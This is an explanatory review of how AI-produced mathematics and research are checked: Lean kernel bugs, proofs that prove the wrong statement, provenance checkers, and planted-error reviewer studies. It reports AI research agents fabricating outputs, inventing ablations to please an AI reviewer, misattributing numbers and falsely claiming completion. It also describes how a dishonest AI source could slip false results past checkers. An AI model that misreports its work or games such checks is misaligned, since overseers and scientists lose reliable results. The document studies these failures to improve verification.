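The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd *n* with 3*n* + 1. The disproof was wrong and exploited a bug, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a second checker, accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth much. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

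According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the second checker, nanoda, did not share the kernel's bug. Kumar's disproof exploited a different bug in each program. An honest mistake is very unlikely to do that, so a second checker still protects well against accidents. It protects less against a source that is trying to get a false theorem accepted, but the source must find another bug for every checker added.

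AI systems are good at finding such bugs, so Lean's developers have added four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors, so there is also a version, con-ron, written in another programming language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

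Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so someone who distrusts Claude should hesitate to count con-leche as a fully independent check of a proof Claude found. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. Checkers that third parties had written in several programming languages also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

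### Whether Lean proved the right theorem

A kernel does not check whether a formal statement is the one that people care about. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it can compile.

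Anyone who knows Lean would spot that mistake, but many statements take far longer to read. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has not met anybody who claims to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

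He thinks the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense for accidental errors, because a slip in a definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false and therefore unprovable. The evidence is much weaker if a dishonest source wrote both the definitions and the proof, since that source could pick a wrong definition under which the theorem still holds. The Riemann proof avoids this problem by using Mathlib's definition.

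Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but readers may take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the headline result.

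### A right theorem with a wrong written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem: if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* ≥ −1. They gave an OpenAI chatbot the following false proof and asked for a Lean version that compiles:

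*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are non-negative.

The factorisation is wrong. At *x* = 0 the right-hand side is −1, while *p*(0) = 1. The reason is wrong as well, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The correct factorisation is

*p*(*x*) = (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)²,

where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is non-negative for *x* ≥ −1. The chatbot used the correct one, and Lean accepted its proof. So the theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but a reader who took the pass as approval of the written proof would come away believing a false factorisation.

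When code is revised until Lean accepts it, the argument can change, just as the statement can. Bastounis and colleagues point out that an AI system has an incentive to find a different argument when the written one is wrong.

They found milder mismatches in a much more important proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a suitable external force, meaning that a smooth flow breaks down in finite time. The paper came with a Lean proof. One mismatch concerns a step that undoes a certain kind of differentiation on a periodic function *F*. The paper states that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* is enough to control *m* derivatives of the result, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5.

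The paper's count of *m* + 4 derivatives comes from splitting *F* into waves. Controlling that many derivatives makes the amplitude of a wave of frequency *k* shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. Taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies this bound by (1 + |*k*|)<sup>*m*</sup>, and undoing the differentiation multiplies it by one more factor of 1 + |*k*|, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−3</sup>. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to |*k*|, so the sum is finite, like the sum of 1/*k*². The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it uses a general-purpose result that leaves an exponent of −4.

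The Lean version of this estimate is weaker, but evidently strong enough for the main theorem, since the whole proof compiles. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere, because Lean has not checked that one. Bastounis and colleagues found that a second estimate, involving the fluid's pressure, has both a different bound and a different method of proof in the Lean version. When they told an OpenAI model where to look, it reported the same two discrepancies after about three minutes each.

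Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof still needs ordinary peer review, though they concede that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, so the dispute is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Peer review of the written proof hardly matters to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to mathematicians who learn from the argument or borrow parts of it, because a dishonest source could exploit their trust by attaching a valid Lean proof to a paper with a false lemma.

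### Why no program can judge every translation

Bastounis and colleagues prove that software cannot, in general, do one part of checking whether a translation is faithful. For example, a textbook might define *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if no such *n* exists, then *r* doesn't exist either, and the remark doesn't refer to any number.

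The equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so no value of *n* fits the definition. In Lean, though, the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A careless translation therefore gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity because 4 = 4.

The mistake is easy to see here. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns besides *n*, whether such an *n* exists. This holds even if the algorithm can consult an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). Bastounis and colleagues conclude informally from this theorem and a more general version that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

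That conclusion applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. It does not rule out a program that handles most papers correctly and answers "undecided" for the rest, or one that requires a proof that *n* exists before going further. It also gives no reason to think people would be better at finding out whether *n* exists. People do have an advantage in knowing what they meant, as with the earlier claim about a maximum of 0.37, which was true only as a rounded number.

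In practice, AI systems have done badly at much easier cases. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project at Meta that translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean in the spring of 2026. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations preserved the original meaning. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, went through that book and could not find a statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's assessment of one book, but the AI reviewers had passed that book.

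### The fidelity audit

To catch such mismatches, Eigner and colleagues combine the precautions mentioned earlier (frozen claims, literal back-translation and perturbed inputs) into a full audit. The audit checks each claim with several tools that are trusted for different reasons, such as formal proof and numerical calculation. Each tool's check is based on the frozen wording rather than on another tool's code, since copied code would repeat any misreading of the claim.

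The back-translation can expose a step that no tool has checked. Eigner and colleagues tried two claims, one of which was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The mathematical software MATLAB could not prove this directly, so the AI running the test had it write *n* as 6*k* + *r* and check the six possible remainders *r* one at a time. This argument is valid, but the back-translation flagged the step from "every *n*" to "six remainders", which MATLAB had not checked because it appeared only in a code comment.

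An auditor who sees only the claims, the original text and the finished code then looks for differences between them. One way is to change one assumption at a time and repeat the check. In the polynomial example, the auditor could change *x* ≥ −1 to *x* ≥ −2. This makes the theorem false, because *p*(−2) = −9, so the check should fail. If it still passes, the code never used the assumption.

Each claim receives one of five verdicts, and a person makes the final decision. A claim is "faithful" if the audit finds no difference, and "proof changed" if it is proved by a different argument, as with the polynomial. It is "statement changed" if the code proves something else, such as Corollary 5.4 instead of Lech's conjecture. A claim whose meaning nobody has settled is "undecided", and one for which a faithful attempt failed is "not proven". If several verdicts apply, the claim gets the most serious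 one. "Statement changed" ranks as the most serious because readers would take the result as an answer to the original question.

These are sensible precautions, but there is almost no evidence yet of how well they work. Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on only two claims and did not run the audit itself on either, so they do not know how many mismatches it would find or how much work it would take. In their test, the same AI wrote the code for every tool and all the back-translations, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, a back-translation also has to be faithful, so the original translation problem recurs in the other direction. If the source may be dishonest, someone else should at least write the back-translations.

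### Rerunning statistics and simulations

Rerunning a statistical analysis establishes less than checking a proof in Lean. If a checker reruns C-17's script and gets p = 0.003, the calculation is reproducible. To rule out a bug in the statistics package, the checker can repeat the test in another package. Eigner and colleagues describe, but have not evaluated, a set-up that runs every analysis in both Python and R. It confirms that both read the same data file, and for simple formulas the results should agree to about one part in a million. If they agree that closely, the arithmetic is almost certainly right.

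Python and R may both have run the wrong test. Suppose each of the twelve patients supplied cells for three dishes, and the script treats the results as 36 independent readings. If dishes from the same patient give nearly identical results, the 36 readings carry little more information than 12 would. The uncertainty is then about √3, or 1.7, times as large as the script calculates, so the test statistic should be about 1.71 instead of 2.97, and p about 0.09 instead of 0.003. Python and R would both report 0.003 because the script treats the readings as independent. A statistician who knew how the cells were grown would find the mistake quickly, but the spreadsheet may not show which dishes came from which patient.

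The same thing can happen with the number of tests. If the script compared 20 combinations of dose and time and printed only the best one, a standard correction multiplies the p-value by 20 and gives 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Eigner and colleagues' set-up applies no such correction unless the analysis plan specifies one. That is reasonable for an honest researcher's plan, but a dishonest source can leave the correction out of the plan to keep the p-value low. Reading the code would reveal the other 19 comparisons if they are in the script. If the AI ran them somewhere else and deleted them, only a record of its earlier runs would reveal them.

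Rerunning an analysis cannot show whether anybody measured the numbers in the spreadsheet. Confirming that Python and R used the same file shows only that the file did not change between the two runs.

Simulations have the same weakness. Suppose the prediction that C-17 is safe for the liver comes from a simulation of its concentration in the blood. With a steady dose, the concentration settles at the dose rate divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body clears of the compound each hour. If a patient receives 10 milligrams an hour and the simulation assumes a clearance of 5 litres an hour, it predicts 2 milligrams per litre. If the true clearance is 2 litres an hour, the concentration reaches 5 milligrams per litre. If liver damage begins at 4, the simulation would make a harmful dose look safe. A different or more precise solver would give the same wrong prediction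 from the same assumed clearance. To find the error, the checker has to measure how quickly people clear the compound.

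## What audits of AI research agents have found

Many research projects happen entirely on a computer. When an AI research agent, a language model that writes and runs code and keeps its own files, carries out such a project, it leaves a record in its scripts, logs and output files. An auditor who has the whole record can compare what the agent did with what it reported. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that the two often differ.

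### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, all among the strongest available in August 2026, on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. Nobody had yet published any of these follow-ups. One problem was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Every agent attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent started with the original paper, its code and its data, had no time limit and could use the internet. It had to submit its own code and logs with its paper.

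Nobody knew the right answers, so Lee and colleagues worked with the scientists to set three conditions that any acceptable paper would have to meet. Integrity requires an honest account of the work. For example, every reported number must trace back to an entry in the logs. Completeness requires all the files that the task asks for. Sufficiency requires the paper to reach the standard that the scientist set for that problem. The agents could read all these requirements before they started. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, then answered a detailed list of questions about each paper four times, and a paper passed a question if at least three of the four answers were favourable.

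None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, because none reached the scientists' standard. Only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only three agents passed that check on any problem: GPT-6-Astra on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers failed in more than one way. Only two presented typed-in values as computed results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's written reasons and found that most failures of this kind involved work that resembled the description without quite matching it. Examples include a claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320,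 and a claim of ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

Even discrepancies this small can make a paper fail, because it must pass every one of about 18 integrity questions. An agent that passed each question 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time. The 114 papers that failed were therefore not necessarily mostly false. But the strict rule explains only part of the result. If passing 90% of the questions had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passing papers.

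Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the failures happened. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work as proof that it had met a broader requirement. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script ran them at only one. The agent then checked for completeness against the script's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

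### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A failed integrity check does not show whether the agent made a number up or copied it from the wrong place. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, searching the agent's files for a result that gave each value for the quantity the paper described. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and 6 did not appear at all.

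Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample overrepresented numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for that lowers the share to 81%. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992, which came from a run of the baseline method. Another gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed model, but the figure was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the value in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken.

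The six missing numbers are not necessarily fabrications, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper. The labels look fairly reliable. A second annotator labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on 45, but only after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, and all the numbers come from one set of tasks.

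Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents typically did the work but attributed some results to the wrong experiment, and treat this as a record-keeping problem. That is plausible, but the labels can't show whether an agent confused two files or picked the more flattering number. A real number might also serve a deceptive agent better than an invented one, because anyone who searches the files will find it. It would help to know whether the errors favour the agents' own methods more often than they hurt them, though this could also happen innocently if agents recheck only disappointing numbers.

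### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the agent's files for each number isn't enough to verify it, because misattributed numbers also appear in those files. Such a search accepted 87–95% of the numbers labelled as lacking proper support, depending on the sample.

The search would do little better at catching invented numbers, because agents' files contain so many values that an invented one can easily match by chance. If a project's files hold 10,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 63% of all four-digit decimals will appear in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by adding 7 to the last decimal place of each number, so that every number was wrong. The search still found 88% of the altered values in the files.

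Their alternative is a provenance checker, an ordinary program without AI, which looks for a result whose label fits the paper's description. It first collects decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper and stores each with its context (the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption). It then lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs with their context, such as a column name. This second list leaves out the paper's own text, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in the agent's prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.

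Next, the program finds every file entry that rounds to the number in the paper, and scores how well the two contexts agree:

score = shared words / √(all words × words in the paper's context).

"All words" means the distinct words that occur in either context. Suppose the paper's context has eight words and the file entry's has six. If they share four words, the score is 4/√(10 × 8), or about 0.45. If they share only one, the score is 1/√(13 × 8), or about 0.10, below the threshold of 0.12. The program ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw readings, because summary figures rarely come from such data.

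A number can still score high by chance when a file holds many similar numbers under similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, skipping 0.4583 itself. The program certifies a number only if its score reaches the threshold and beats every decoy's score.

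One paper in the sample reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain of particles. The program found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for a data encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human annotators had labelled the entropy traceable and the encoder result misattributed.

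The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the threshold and the decoy rule before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have tuned them to the answers. The program certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper, after correction for the extra certified numbers deliberately included in the sample.

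A number without a certificate is still more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 126 results that the program did not certify, the annotators had traced 80 to the right source. Treating all 126 as false would wrongly reject those 80 in order to catch 46 unsupported numbers, so a person needs to check uncertified numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked closely at 37 of the supported numbers that the program missed. For 13, the program had found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once and so contained many unrelated words. In 6 cases the decoys scored equally well, and in 18 a different entry had the highest score.

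An AI system can do some of that checking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators, it recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. Among the 129 results not used for tuning, 52 numbers passed both checks, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible arrangement is to let the program certify the numbers it can and use the AI to decide which of the rest a person should examine first.

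None of this protects against an agent that falsifies its own files, because the program compares two things the agent wrote. If an agent typed an entropy of 0.87487 into a results file under the right label without running any simulation, the program would certify it. Auditors would have to rerun the code or use logs from a system the agent can't edit. They also need the full record of every run, which Lee and colleagues published but few papers provide.

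### How much depends on the judge

The figure of 114 failures comes from a single AI judge, which is also the model behind the best-scoring agent. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists who proposed the problems. It agreed with all 41 criticisms the scientists made about whether a paper had met its research goal. However, the scientists were asked to review the papers, not to audit the code and logs. The comparison also counts only their criticisms, so it doesn't measure how often the judge fails sound work.

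Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, where the first judge had passed 6. The two disagreed on eight papers, seven of which only the second judge passed. Both found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with openly available weights, with Anthropic's in between.

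The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers the difference could easily be chance. Nobody has worked out which judge was right when they disagreed. The pass rate clearly depends on the judge, although 18 of the 30 papers failed even under the more lenient one. Rerunning the same judge would not have revealed this dependence, because the first judge gave the same integrity verdict all four times on 124 of the 135 papers.

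A judge may also check too few numbers. The first judge had only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers were traceable, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their program on 99 of the papers, it certified 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's numbers and only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. They hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they read only 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand.

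### Invented outputs and experiments

Outright fabrication was rare in that set of papers, but other audits found clear cases. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results with code written from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, so the graders had correct answers for comparison. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% on average, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

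In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then filled the required output files with hard-coded values or numbers from simple formulas. One task called for simulating a chain of interacting quantum particles by sweeping along the chain repeatedly to refine the answer. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but its final sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures plotted exponential curves with preset decay constants instead of simulation results. Several of these figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

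The instructions had prohibited typed-in outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually drift from their instructions during long tasks. Their paper doesn't report how many outputs were fabricated, so the rate can't be compared with the two papers out of 135 in the other audit. The agents in that audit were newer and had no time limit, whereas those reproducing physics papers had at most six hours, which may have made shortcuts more likely.

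Some wrong results in the physics tasks came from real calculations. In a nuclear physics task, an agent solved a simplified equation instead of the full one. Its total binding energies were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. Those energies could pass a provenance check, because the agent had computed them. Qiu and colleagues could see the error only because they knew the right answer, which nobody has for an open research problem.

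Pressure from reviewers can also lead AI agents to fabricate results. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that takes a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the result. An AI reviewer comments on each draft, and the system revises it. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes), the system often reported ones it had not run, and the reviewer's score then went up.

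Explicitly telling the system not to invent data wasn't enough to stop it from doing so. Giving it a clear, structured summary of the experiments it had run helped more. But when Miyai and colleagues compared the finished papers with the code and results, they still found descriptions of minor experiments the system had never run. These were in the supporting analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

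The reviewer could not have caught the fabrications because it saw only the paper. Its scores were also a poor guide to honesty. For one of the three starting papers, Miyai and colleagues selected a version that a separate AI reviewer had scored 6. Two other versions had scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more false numbers and claims. If developers pick drafts by such scores, or train systems to raise them, they may favour the more convincing fabrications.

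The same system sometimes produced false improvements without inventing any numbers. In one project, the task was to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the test program processed them in batches that each contained only one kind. The system's code adjusted the scores using each batch's average, so every image's score included information about the rest of its batch. The measured performance rose, and the logs would have shown the same increase, but the method would not work as well on batches that mixed the two kinds. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognise the mistake immediately.

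Earlier agents did no better. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark MLR-Bench, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the coding-agent tasks they examined.

### What an agent's own account is worth

A checker without time to read the code and logs may be tempted to rely on the agent's statement that it has finished the job. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such statements are by giving twelve AI models 97 scientific tasks, such as measuring how fast cells close a wound in a set of microscope images and writing up the statistics. A model passed a task only if it met every requirement, including files, figures, numbers and a report that agreed with one another. The best models passed 20 of the 97.

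Ten of the models ran in the same software, Claude Code, for a total of 970 attempts. The agent claimed completion in its final message in 75.5% of the 849 attempts that failed and 90.1% of the 121 that passed. A claim of completion therefore multiplies the odds that an attempt passed by only about 1.2 (0.901/0.755), raising the probability from 12.5% to about 14.5%.

Many of these claims were nearly true, since missing a single requirement failed a task. The best model had an average score of 87.9 out of 100. But 61% of the attempts that scored below 50 also ended by claiming completion. Apodex, the company behind the test, also entered its own model, which passed 12.4% of the tasks at best. As in the other audits, the claims could reflect poor self-checking as easily as an attempt to deceive.

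A report can also match its files and still draw the wrong conclusion. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Kosmos*, a paper on a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The system analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, reads around 1,500 papers and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. Scientists rated 102 statements from three reports by redoing the analyses or searching the literature themselves, without seeing the code or publications that Kosmos had cited. Their ratings are therefore more independent than a comparison of a paper with its own files, although the developer chose the reports and the scientists had to take the original dataset as given.

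The evaluators judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. That last figure comes from only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. It is still a concern because a proposed mechanism, such as C-17's action on protein Q, is this kind of interpretation.

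In one report, Kosmos drew an overconfident conclusion from accurate data. It analysed the chemical contents of mouse brains and correctly found that cooling had changed the levels of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset was not enough to establish this. It contained the amount of each chemical at a single moment, but distinguishing recycling from new production requires measuring how the amounts change over time.

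## Experiments with planted errors in papers and analyses

Auditors of unknown material can count the problems they find, but not the ones they miss. Lee and colleagues' judge failed 114 of 135 AI-written papers, and nobody knows what problems it missed in the other 21. In a planted-error experiment, researchers can measure how much reviewers miss because they put the errors in themselves. If they plant ten errors in a paper and a reviewer finds three, the reviewer's detection rate is 30%. The better experiments also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find all ten errors by objecting to every sentence.

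Planted errors are also new. As *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out, an AI reviewer cannot look them up online, as it might with a mistake that readers have already reported. (A system that found the original paper could still compare the two versions.)

### Human reviewers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, nobody commented on more than five. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers who did not know they were in a study did about as well as the others.

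Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with an invented report of a migraine trial, which contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

In the largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

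Two of the three groups of reviewers also received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. According to ASAPbio's summary of the *BMJ* trial, this benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

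A reviewer's individual ability seems to matter more than a short course. Callaham and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers whom editors had rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a test manuscript as reviewers with poor ratings.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but this helps less than the averages suggest because some errors are much easier to find than others. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, three reviewers together would find about 66% of them (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>). In all three *BMJ* papers, however, reviewers most often noticed the same error, biased randomisation (a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments). More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers spotted it.

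Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 5% chance of finding each of six hard ones. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers together find only about 43% of the nine errors, and there is an 86% chance that all three will miss any given hard error. An honest author will probably make errors of both kinds, whereas a dishonest source that knew which errors were hard to find would make only those.

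### AI reviewers that see only the paper

AI reviewers have struggled with subtle errors too. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to create 713 test cases, each a peer-reviewed paper with one inserted error that invalidates a central claim. GPT-5, the best model then available, identified the error in 39.1% of cases when allowed to name ten suspicious passages in each. That figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 30% for human reviewers, who faced different errors and weren't asked to list ten guesses.

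In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about machine-learning experiments that nobody had run. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers from the text alone. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers first had the reviewing models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and chose the mark that gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's own 32%. Between 32% and 67% of the invented papers passed, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results, so they did at least as well as the real ones. With a slightly lower mark, 49% to 82% passed.

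At least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity in 31–52% of the invented papers, and most of these warnings came from o3. But o3 still gave a passing score to 26–52% of the papers it had flagged, so an editor who looked only at the scores would have missed those warnings.

Jiang and colleagues then mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real ones and asked the reviewers directly whether each paper contained fabricated material. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%; guessing would give 50%. The best result came from o3, which flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. If 5% of a journal's submissions were invented, a flag from o3 would raise the probability of fabrication to only about 9%. When o3's only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones.

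Asking for an integrity check as part of the review raised the share of papers that drew a concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share that passed, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues do not say how much of the rise in passes came from real papers, so it may be less of a problem than it looks. They suggest that a paper with an integrity warning shouldn't be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning.

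These models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably detect more. But the writing model had no information about its reviewers and got no feedback from them, so this was not a very determined attempt to deceive.

### Adding more critics

Another response is to have several AI systems criticise each claim. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. Its main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

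The critics made the models much more likely to miss true claims, because the models answered "uncertain" when they might otherwise have risked a wrong verdict. In many conditions a model accepted no claims, so its false discovery rate was undefined (zero divided by zero). A checker who called all of 400 compounds uncertain would avoid approving any worthless drugs but would also miss every useful one.

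Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o erred in this direction, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite and accepted nearly every claim, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. Any reviewer that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so the 0.75 mostly reflects the mix of claims. The false discovery rate rose for all five models when they repeatedly refined their own work.

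*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. Five models are a small sample for such a general claim, but the results show that the same critics can make one model too strict and another too lenient. A laboratory would have to measure both kinds of error for its own model before relying on its critics.

### Auditors with the full research record

Critics who read only the same text all lack the information it leaves out. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI auditor can also read the record of the research. The research agent in the paper, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves every query, result and version of its code in an ordered series of checkpoints.

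Queen and colleagues compared this record with those of two other systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars by how their brightness varies. One was Kosmos, which had left a set of notebooks, and the other was an ordinary coding agent, which had left one large folder of logs, code and figures. They took 50 claims from each system's final account and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An AI auditor then had to pick out the altered claims and cite evidence against them.

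They scored the auditor with a measure called F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flags one true claim scores 48/50, or 0.96. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record, and lower with Kosmos's notebooks and the coding agent's logs. Given only the altered reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Finding four of the 25 with one false alarm would score about 0.27, and flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67.

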